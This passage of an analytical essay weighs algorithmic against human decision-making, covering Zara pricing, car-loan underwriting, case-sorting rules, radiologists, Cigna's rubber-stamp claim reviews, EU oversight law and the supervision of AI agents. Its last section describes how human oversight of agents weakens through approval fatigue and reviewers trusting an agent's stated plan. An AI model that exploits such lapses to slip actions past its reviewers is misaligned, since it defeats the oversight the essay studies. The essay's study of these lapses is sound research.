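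This is a problem for the argument from private information, which tends to assume that people use what they know. But no hotel in the study let the algorithm set its prices, and the gain depends on how hard the managers, who run family hotels and have plenty of other things to do, find it to change prices. In the same model, delegation is clearly worse if the manager knows enough and can change prices easily enough. The simulation also compares only the existing arrangement with full delegation. Since most of the gain comes from speed, I expect a hotel could get much of it by letting each recommendation take effect unless the manager objects.

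### Clearance sales at Zara

Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, did act, but often on the wrong measure. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a system that recommends price cuts for end-of-season sales. Zara tested it in a controlled experiment in all its Belgian and Irish shops in the 2008 autumn and winter season, and revenue from the sales rose by almost 6%. In 2010 the company gave the system to its managers in other countries and left them the final say.

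In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how managers set Zara's prices over seven sales campaigns. Before the system was introduced, managers had based prices on how soon the stock would run out, and many continued to do so. The system was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which could mean holding a price while stock sold slowly. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers departed from the recommendations more often when a product would take longer to sell out and when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers with more prices to set were slightly more likely to accept the recommendations.

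According to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers sometimes ignored more than half of the recommendations, and those who overrode more of them earned less revenue. The overrides may not have caused the lower revenue, since a manager in a difficult market might both override more and sell less. Still, the case counts against the argument that people understand a firm's aims better than software does, because the managers were pursuing an older aim while the software had the right one.

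Zara responded by leaving the decision with managers and giving them more information. It first added the expected revenue to their screens, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that they could tell whether the figure was good. Together, the two additions raised franchise managers' acceptance of recommendations by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%, so managers still changed more than four in ten.

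### Underwriters with something to gain

The cleanest comparison of people with an algorithm comes from car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American lender that randomly assigned each application to an automated system or to a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a default rate 6.8% lower. The underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier and more complex ones, where many people would expect human judgement to help most.

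The underwriters' private interest seems to explain part of the gap. Car dealers send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter has to offer attractive terms to win the loan. This lender required a special exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, but an underwriter could offer the same sort of borrower a competitive rate just below that line. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters made more loans just below the line, to riskier people and at lower rates. After three years, the default rate on loans there was 8 percentage points lower for the system's loans than for the underwriters'. Indarte (2021), discussing the study, noted that underwriters earned about $41 per contract plus a quarterly performance payment, which gave them a reason to close deals.

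A lender might fix some of this by changing how it pays people. The profit figures are per loan made, so they don't show how many borrowers each side won. Part of the lender's gain also came from borrowers paying more, since the system charged 0.44 percentage points more interest. Either the system or an underwriter handled each application alone, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an underwriter can overrule the system.

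The more serious reply is that algorithms can do worse than people when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human car-loan decisions before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Lenders in the data automated more decisions above certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare otherwise similar borrowers on either side of those scores. The two methods did equally well before the pandemic, but once it began, borrowers with automated approvals defaulted more often. Human underwriters had reacted by lending less against each car and for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they anticipated layoffs and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated.

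This was not a randomised experiment, and the comparison covers mainly borrowers with fairly high scores. A second comparison, between fully automated lenders and lenders that also used people, covers riskier borrowers and supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because those lenders may differ in other ways. During the pandemic, lenders with underwriters sent them only somewhat more applications, because the underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow. A lender that had dismissed all its underwriters would have found it even harder to increase human review.

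### What a failure costs

The case for the algorithm is partly about money. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model a firm that gives each task to the person or AI agent that can do it at the lowest cost, including an allowance for risk. A person's cost is pay, which rises with skill, plus the risk of mistakes, absence and resignation. An AI agent's cost includes running it, providing the capability the task needs, and a share of the fixed cost of building it. That share shrinks as the firm uses the agent more often. The allowance for risk covers unreliable output, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation.

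Some invented numbers for the supermarket illustrate this. Suppose the manager spends two minutes on each order at £15 an hour, which costs 50p, and her mistakes add an average of 10p, for a total of 60p. The ordering system costs £20,000 a year plus 1p per order. One shop placing 40 orders a day would pay £1.38 per order for the system, so the manager is cheaper. Across 100 such shops, the system costs only 2.4p per order. If one order in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs £1,000, that adds an average of 10p per order, and the system is still far cheaper. If each such failure costs £10,000, it adds £1 per order, which makes the manager cheaper.

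Having her check every order the system proposes is expensive too. If each check takes the same two minutes, she must prevent at least half of the £10,000 failures to cover the cost of her time, even if she adds no mistakes. She must prevent more than 92% of them for the system with her checking to be cheaper than her doing the ordering herself. In one shop, such a failure would occur about once every eight months, so she would have to stay alert through thousands of sound recommendations.

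Banerjee and colleagues treat the risk as known, but a firm with a new AI agent may have little idea how large it is. If the firm uses one system everywhere, a single fault can also affect everything at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing software that listed thousands of products at a penny, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers, and another case in which a textbook's price reached $23 million. A person would have noticed either error at a glance. A simple limit on prices would also have prevented both, and more cheaply, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

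The model also implies that if AI costs keep falling while human costs stay the same, a firm that has rightly switched a task to AI never needs to switch back. This assumes that switching is nearly free and that the AI's risks do not rise. For car lenders, those risks rose during the pandemic, and the lenders' trouble finding underwriters suggests that switching back may be costly.

### When keeping control is cheap

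The amount a firm loses by leaving a person in charge varies a great deal and is sometimes almost nothing. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies an automated adviser that a French asset manager introduced in 2017 for employees' savings plans. The software proposes a mix of investments and emails savers when their portfolios drift too far from it. Savers can follow or ignore the advice.

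Bianchi and Brière calculated what the same savers would have earned if the software had made the adjustments itself. Keeping control cost them about 0.025% a year on average, or less than €9 on the average balance of €34,811, so they got nearly all the benefit of the advice while still making the decision. Savers who took the service earned about two percentage points a year more than people who had looked into it and declined, partly because they held more shares.

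The savers' case probably differs from the hotels' because waiting costs savers less. A portfolio slightly off target loses little in a few weeks, whereas a hotel cannot resell last night's room at a better price. The emails also closed most of the gap between the savers' actual and target shareholdings. And the savers were deciding about their own money, so they had no reason to behave like an underwriter trying to win a contract.

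However, these savers had chosen to sign up, and people who were forced to use the service might ignore its advice more often. The average also includes periods when markets fell, in late 2018 and early 2020, and savers were much less likely to follow the advice. Anyone who stopped following it then may have lost much more than €9 by having the final say.

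## The case for dividing decisions case by case

A firm can let an algorithm decide some cases and a person decide others. The chain's ordering system might do better than any manager on an ordinary Tuesday but badly in the week of a street festival. It then makes sense to let the system order on ordinary Tuesdays and the manager order for the festival. People who hold this view usually add that in many cases the algorithm or the person should decide alone. In the experiments described above, showing people the algorithm's figure and letting them decide produced worse results, on average, than the better of the two alone.

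Some versions of this view sort whole tasks by type. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) would have AI work alone, assist people or challenge them, depending on how risky and complex the task is. This scheme is easy to explain to staff, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues replace much of that judgement with a measurement.

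### A rule for sorting cases

Their method covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. For each case, an AI estimates the probability x that the answer is yes. The estimates must be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases where the estimate is 70%.

If the firm lets the AI decide, the AI answers yes when x is above 0.5 and no when it is below. Its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. When x is 0.9, it answers yes and is right 90% of the time, and when x is 0.2, it answers no and is right 80% of the time.

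The firm can instead show x to a person and let her decide. V(x) is the chance that she then gets the case right. It reflects everything that affects her answer, including what she knows, how hard she tries and how badly she misreads the estimate. The firm doesn't need to separate these to measure V(x). It only has to show people the AI's estimate on cases whose answers it already knows and count how often they are right. If the firm cares only about accuracy, it should automate every case in which max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x) and give people the rest.

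Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments to check. The AI estimates a 95% chance that its answer is right for 600 of them and a 60% chance for the other 400. People who see this estimate are right 88% of the time on the first group and 75% of the time on the second.

| Who decides | Right answers where the AI is 95% sure (600 cases) | Right answers where the AI is 60% sure (400 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
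| The AI decides everything | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 528 | 300 | 828 |
| The AI decides the 600 and people decide the 400 | 570 | 300 | 870 |

A bank that compared only the totals would keep people deciding every payment, because they get 828 right and the AI gets 810. Dividing the payments between them gets 42 more right than people do alone, and people handle 400 payments instead of 1,000.

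When the AI in this example is 95% sure, people could be right 95% of the time by copying it, but they are right only 88% of the time. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than copying the AI, so V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), and a firm that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to automate. Automation therefore improves accuracy only because people misuse the AI's estimate, though firms may also automate to save on wages.

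The method relies on the strong assumption that V(x) depends only on the probability, not on how the firm words it or what it does with other cases. Someone who sees an estimate of 70% must do as well as someone who learns that the estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. If that holds, a firm can measure V(x) once and then calculate the result of any sorting rule without trying it out. There are far too many rules to test one by one, because the firm can choose both which cases to automate and how precisely to report the estimate in the others.

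### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and his co-authors tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The screen showed a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, and accurate probability estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

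The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. But the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone, so the best rule was to automate those statements.

In September 2024, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The researchers had already used data from the first stage to predict the results.

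| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

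The predictions were off by at most 1.6 percentage points, although four of the five arrangements were new. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimate. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are somewhat easier for people too.

The best split beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and beat people who saw the exact estimate by 2.6. These gains were much smaller than in the bank example, but the saving in labour was larger. People who judged every statement took about 45 seconds on each. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, human time fell to an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero.

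Once the AI had decided the high-confidence cases, showing people its estimate in the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An estimate near 50% tells people little. When people decided every case, as the law or company policy may require, seeing the estimate raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as the exact figure.

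Collecting people's opinions on every statement and using a formula to combine them with the AI's estimate would have helped little. The best formula the researchers found was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% from splitting the cases. Hiding confident estimates to keep people working harder, as some theories of effort recommend, would have reduced accuracy. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when its estimate was 50%, but seeing the estimate improved accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it.

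When participants did worse than a confident AI, it was mainly because they thought too highly of their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas getting people to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. If that is right, telling staff how good the AI is will do little, and they need to hear how often they are wrong themselves. Similarly, in a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, feedback on managers' own hiring performance raised the rate at which they delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%.

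### What a better AI leaves for people

Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and his co-authors could reuse it to calculate what would happen with a newer model. They took a random sample of 5,000 statements and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, this time with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
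| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people under the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still decide about one case in seven, but the split's advantage over full automation shrinks from more than two percentage points to less than half of one. Most of the statements left to people lie near the edge of the range, where people and the model are almost equally accurate. At about 45 seconds a statement, each additional right answer would take around 26 minutes of human work, compared with 15 minutes under GPT-4o. That could be worthwhile for a medical claim but not for a trivia quiz. Giving people the final say on everything would now lower accuracy by more than three percentage points.

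These are calculations, not a new experiment. They assume that a person who sees an estimate of 60% from Sol does as well as one who saw 60% from GPT-4o. That seems to overestimate how well people would do with Sol. GPT-4o's estimate could be uncertain on a question that a quick search would settle, but if Sol's is still uncertain after a web search, a person with a search link will probably struggle too.

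The answer key also has errors. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's supposed mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, though wrong labels also lower people's measured accuracy.

Evidence on generative AI beyond fact-checking also favours dividing the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier meta-analysis. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the person and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better where the person and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks (p = 0.031). Studies that divide the labour may differ in other ways, and the researchers present this finding as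 a hypothesis to test. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

### Radiologists and the same shadow

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well trained professionals use an AI's predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

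The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists therefore had useful private information, which is the main argument for keeping them, but they couldn't combine it properly with the AI's predictions. Their answers moved towards those predictions, and their diagnoses got better when the predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain.

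Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came partly from the same image. Only the second error can make the AI's help harmful. A radiologist who made only the first error would change her mind less often than she should, but the evidence would justify each change.

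Suppose half of all patients referred for a certain problem have it. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 70%. The AI's estimate is also 70%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so the chance is still 70%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, gets 49 to 9, and concludes that the chance is about 84%. If she recommends treatment only above 80%, she will now wrongly recommend it, which she would not have done without the AI.

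The researchers then calculated who should diagnose each patient, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Many more patients would suit a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the prediction with their own information correctly, so training could change how cases should be divided.

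The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The results held when the researchers constructed the standard in other ways, but none of these standards could reveal a mistake that all the specialists shared.

Radiologists and online fact-checkers both did badly at combining their own evidence with an AI's, but apparently for different reasons. In a simple model where the correct weight for each source is 1, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, since there is just one study of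 each group. If it is right, hospitals should teach radiologists how accurate the AI is, while fact-checking sites should focus on showing volunteers how accurate they are without it.

The shadow also affects which tasks are worth sharing. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability in which working together is better. A bread manager whose only evidence is last week's sales has little to add to a system that already uses those sales, even if the system is fairly weak.

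### When sharing a case beats automating it

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, argue that the best use of AI depends on both how capable it is and how it complements the people it works with. Dividing cases between a manager and a system works well when they have different strengths, and having both work on the same case can help when they make different mistakes.

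Having both work on a case pays only if people can tell good advice from bad. Fügener and colleagues give a condition for this. Let p be the AI's chance of being right and h the person's chance without help. Let w be how often she ignores wrong advice when she had the right answer herself, and c how often she ignores correct advice when her own answer was wrong. Automation is more accurate than augmentation if

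[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)] > w/c

The left side compares the AI's odds of being right with hers. The right side measures how well she tells good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, so the left side is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. If she ignores 60% of the wrong advice and 30% of the correct advice, the right side is 2 and automation is more accurate, at 90% against 89.4%. If she ignores only 20% of the correct advice, the right side is 3 and augmentation is more accurate, at 91.2%. The formula assumes her own judgement is equally good whether the AI is right or wrong. If she and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, she catches fewer of its mistakes.

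Fügener and his co-authors also point out that firms can use the labour freed by automation for the most difficult tasks. In the bank example, people would have two and a half times as long for each of the 400 uncertain payments. If the extra time raised their accuracy from 75% to 80%, the number of correct decisions would rise from 870 to 890. Comparisons that hold human effort per case fixed leave out this benefit.

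### Uneven reliability

Cases are harder to sort when an AI is excellent at one question and confidently wrong about another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents the AI's knowledge as points along a line. The AI is reliable near a point and less reliable in the gaps between points, and the user can't see where the points are.

He compares this to a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre spans, which are safe, and eight-metre spans, which sag. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A firm that tests an AI on one question from each area makes the same mistake as an inspector who averages the spans. In the model's basic version, with points scattered at random, staff experience an average error twice as large as such a test measures.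 Adding more points shortens all the gaps but leaves them just as uneven.

Gans concludes that human review is worth most when a system is almost good enough to use without it. Suppose a firm earns £10 on each case where the system is reliable and loses £10 on each case where it isn't, and a reviewer can tell which is which. If the system is reliable in 90% of cases, the firm averages £8 per case without review and £9 with it, so review adds £1. If it is reliable in half, the firm breaks even without review, and review adds £5. If it is reliable in only 10%, the firm would not use the system without review, and review adds £1 by picking out the few good cases.

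The peak depends on the firm being free not to use the system. Gans's formal condition compares review only with blind reliance on the system, and by that measure review becomes more valuable as the system gets worse. Gans also assumes that the reviewer learns exactly how reliable the system is on each case, which would be hard for the manager who has forty product lines to confirm before opening.

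The model also gives a reason not to leave all the sorting to staff. Like the worker in *When Thinking Pays Off*, they will accept a somewhat worse result to save effort, even if they care about errors as much as the firm does. Gans counts this as over-delegation because the firm in his model puts no value on saving them effort. A firm that could use the time they save would want them to delegate some of those cases.

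### What the sorting rule needs

A firm that sorts decisions by the AI's confidence needs that confidence to be accurate. Suppose the bank's AI is right in only 85% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, while people who see its estimate still get 88% of those cases right. Dividing the decisions then produces 510 + 300 = 810 right answers, fewer than the 828 from letting people decide everything. Firms can correct such errors if they have enough past cases. The fact-checking researchers, for example, divided GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true.

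Good raw scores may be harder to get from newer models. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's scores from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false". When they asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. They could not easily get word probabilities from reasoning models such as Sol, so they had to use stated probabilities, which often seemed to be rounded.

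The firm also needs to know the right answers, at least for a sample of cases. A supermarket knows how many loaves it sold, but not how many more it could have sold after the shelf was empty. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Doctors order further tests mainly when the first reading worries them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which such selective checking can leave a decision-maker permanently unsure whether the machine is better. Without that knowledge, a firm cannot be very confident about which cases to give to the machine and which to people.

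The same rule can adapt to a change in the mix of cases. If more payments are hard to classify, it sends more of them to people. The rule becomes less reliable when the model's 95% estimates are no longer right 95% of the time, as may have happened to automated car lenders when the pandemic made old credit scores misleading. Automation can also hide this change, because people no longer judge the cases where the model is confident. A firm could guard against this by sending a small random sample of those cases to people. It would also have to remeasure V(x) from time to time, since both staff and models change after deployment.

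The results may also depend on who took part. The online fact-checkers judged politically neutral statements for small payments, with no career or customers at stake. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that such online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so a firm's own staff might have a higher V(x) and should then decide more of the cases. The radiologists' results suggest that professional skill alone does not solve the problem, but the radiologists were also working outside their normal jobs, on patients whose care no longer depended on their judgments.

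The supermarket's sports day is harder for the rule to handle. The ordering system has no information about the event, so its confidence may be as high as on any other day, and a rule that sorts by confidence would then send the usual order to the bakery. V(x) is an average over all days with the same confidence level, so one day when the manager knows better barely affects it. The fact-checkers lost almost nothing from this kind of sorting, but they relied on general knowledge and web searches rather than local knowledge like the manager's. The chain could let its manager take over a day's order before the system places it. She would then have to remember the sports day without a form to prompt her, and the chain would have to trust her not to take over the order every Saturday.

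## The case that human review is often nominal

People who hold the fourth view think human review is often nominal. A firm or a law requires someone to approve each decision, but that person often lacks the time, information or power to change anything. For example, letting a manager overrule the ordering system achieves little if she has no time to look at the orders. In this view, the reviewer makes the system look safer than it is, and takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. Many of these critics also distrust the algorithm itself, and object that a nominal reviewer makes the algorithm easier to adopt.

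### 1.2 seconds per claim

Insurance rules in many US states require a doctor to review a health claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. According to internal records, its doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

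Cigna drew up a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see the patients' files, and one said that submitting 50 rejections took about ten seconds. One rejection was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld it because the patient had no earlier deficiency on record. An outside reviewer overturned the rejection seven months after the test.

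Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question than to reject them after a proper review, which could cost a few hundred dollars per claim. PxDx made it cheap to reject them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more rejections a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx rejection.

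Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to reject, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

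Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims include breach of fiduciary duty, and that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

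The records show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many rejections were wrong. If the list was nearly always right, careful review would have changed few outcomes. But by ProPublica's account, the doctors could not have found the errors, because the evidence was in files they never opened. Whoever wrote the list therefore had real authority over the claims, though the doctors had formal authority. The savings depended on doctors not opening the files, so this was not a case of tired staff trusting a computer too much. A better screen or more training would not have helped unless Cigna had also wanted slower reviews.

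### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that lawmakers have assumed, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. All of them cover algorithms in government, but many also cover firms, which means that much of the argument applies to firms too.

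| What the policy requires | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision made solely by automated means | 20 | Even a token human role takes a decision outside the rule |
| A person with discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People are bad at judging when the algorithm is wrong |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines the word, and the usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

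Police in London could reject the matches proposed by a live facial recognition system, but they judged matches to be correct about three times as often as the matches were correct. Green also cites research in which people kept deferring to automated systems after being trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether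 it was good enough for that use. Green concludes that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides before anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Some systems fail rarely but in ways that anyone can see, such as the pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million. A firm could reasonably use such a system with a reviewer but refuse to run it without one. Green's evidence is also less uniform than the conclusion suggests. One of the studies cited found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and most of the evidence predates large language models. The argument better supports the claim that anyone who relies on a reviewer to make a system safe should have to show that the reviewer catches the errors that matter.

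### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water to the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, so they had to infer it from another tank, whose reading misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

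In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall in the four minutes before the plane hit the Atlantic, killing 228 people. The controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that US aviation rules make the pilot the final authority over an aircraft, even though software flies it most of the time.

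Green describes a similar case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had investigated badly, but the chief and the software's makers had given him that software to use.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Blame does not always fall on the operator. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. In Cigna's case, ProPublica named three doctors and the number of claims each had rejected, but the patients sued the company.

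### What the law requires in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the oldest of the three main EU laws that require human review of algorithmic decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply where a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

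The word "solely" leaves the gap that Green criticises, and courts have narrowed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers were automated decisions, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. That December, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That brings the legal test close to the question of who had real authority. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", however, so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of twenty can't be sure whether its reliance on the score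 counts as strong.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and lending, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is also meant to keep these people aware of automation bias, though the research Green cites suggests that awareness does not eliminate it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

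The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give these staff the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so what a worker can enforce today depends on whether their country has done so.

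None of these rules applies to the bread order, which has no legal effect on anyone. A bank that relies heavily on a credit score must already comply with Article 22, but it has another year before Article 14 applies.

### Reviewing the work of agents

AI agents give reviewers much more to check. If a software firm needs ten minutes to check one engineer's daily code, and agents let each engineer produce 45 times as much, checking it with the same care would take seven and a half hours a day per engineer. Automated tests could do part of that work, but the firm couldn't ask people to read everything as they used to.

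Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make oversight harder in other ways. A reviewer of a loan application checks one answer, while someone supervising an agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses, the changes it makes and the likely consequences of its next step, all while doing their own work. Because the agent repeatedly asks for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. Mitchell and her co-authors add that long use of such systems erodes the skills needed for oversight.

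They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for authority to act. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. Anthropic's usage records, described earlier, only partly fit the paper's argument, because experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but also interrupted the agent more often.

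A firm can also reduce the number of approvals. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI agents, they say, it is the number a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number depends partly on how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it, which is possible with a draft email but not a sent one.

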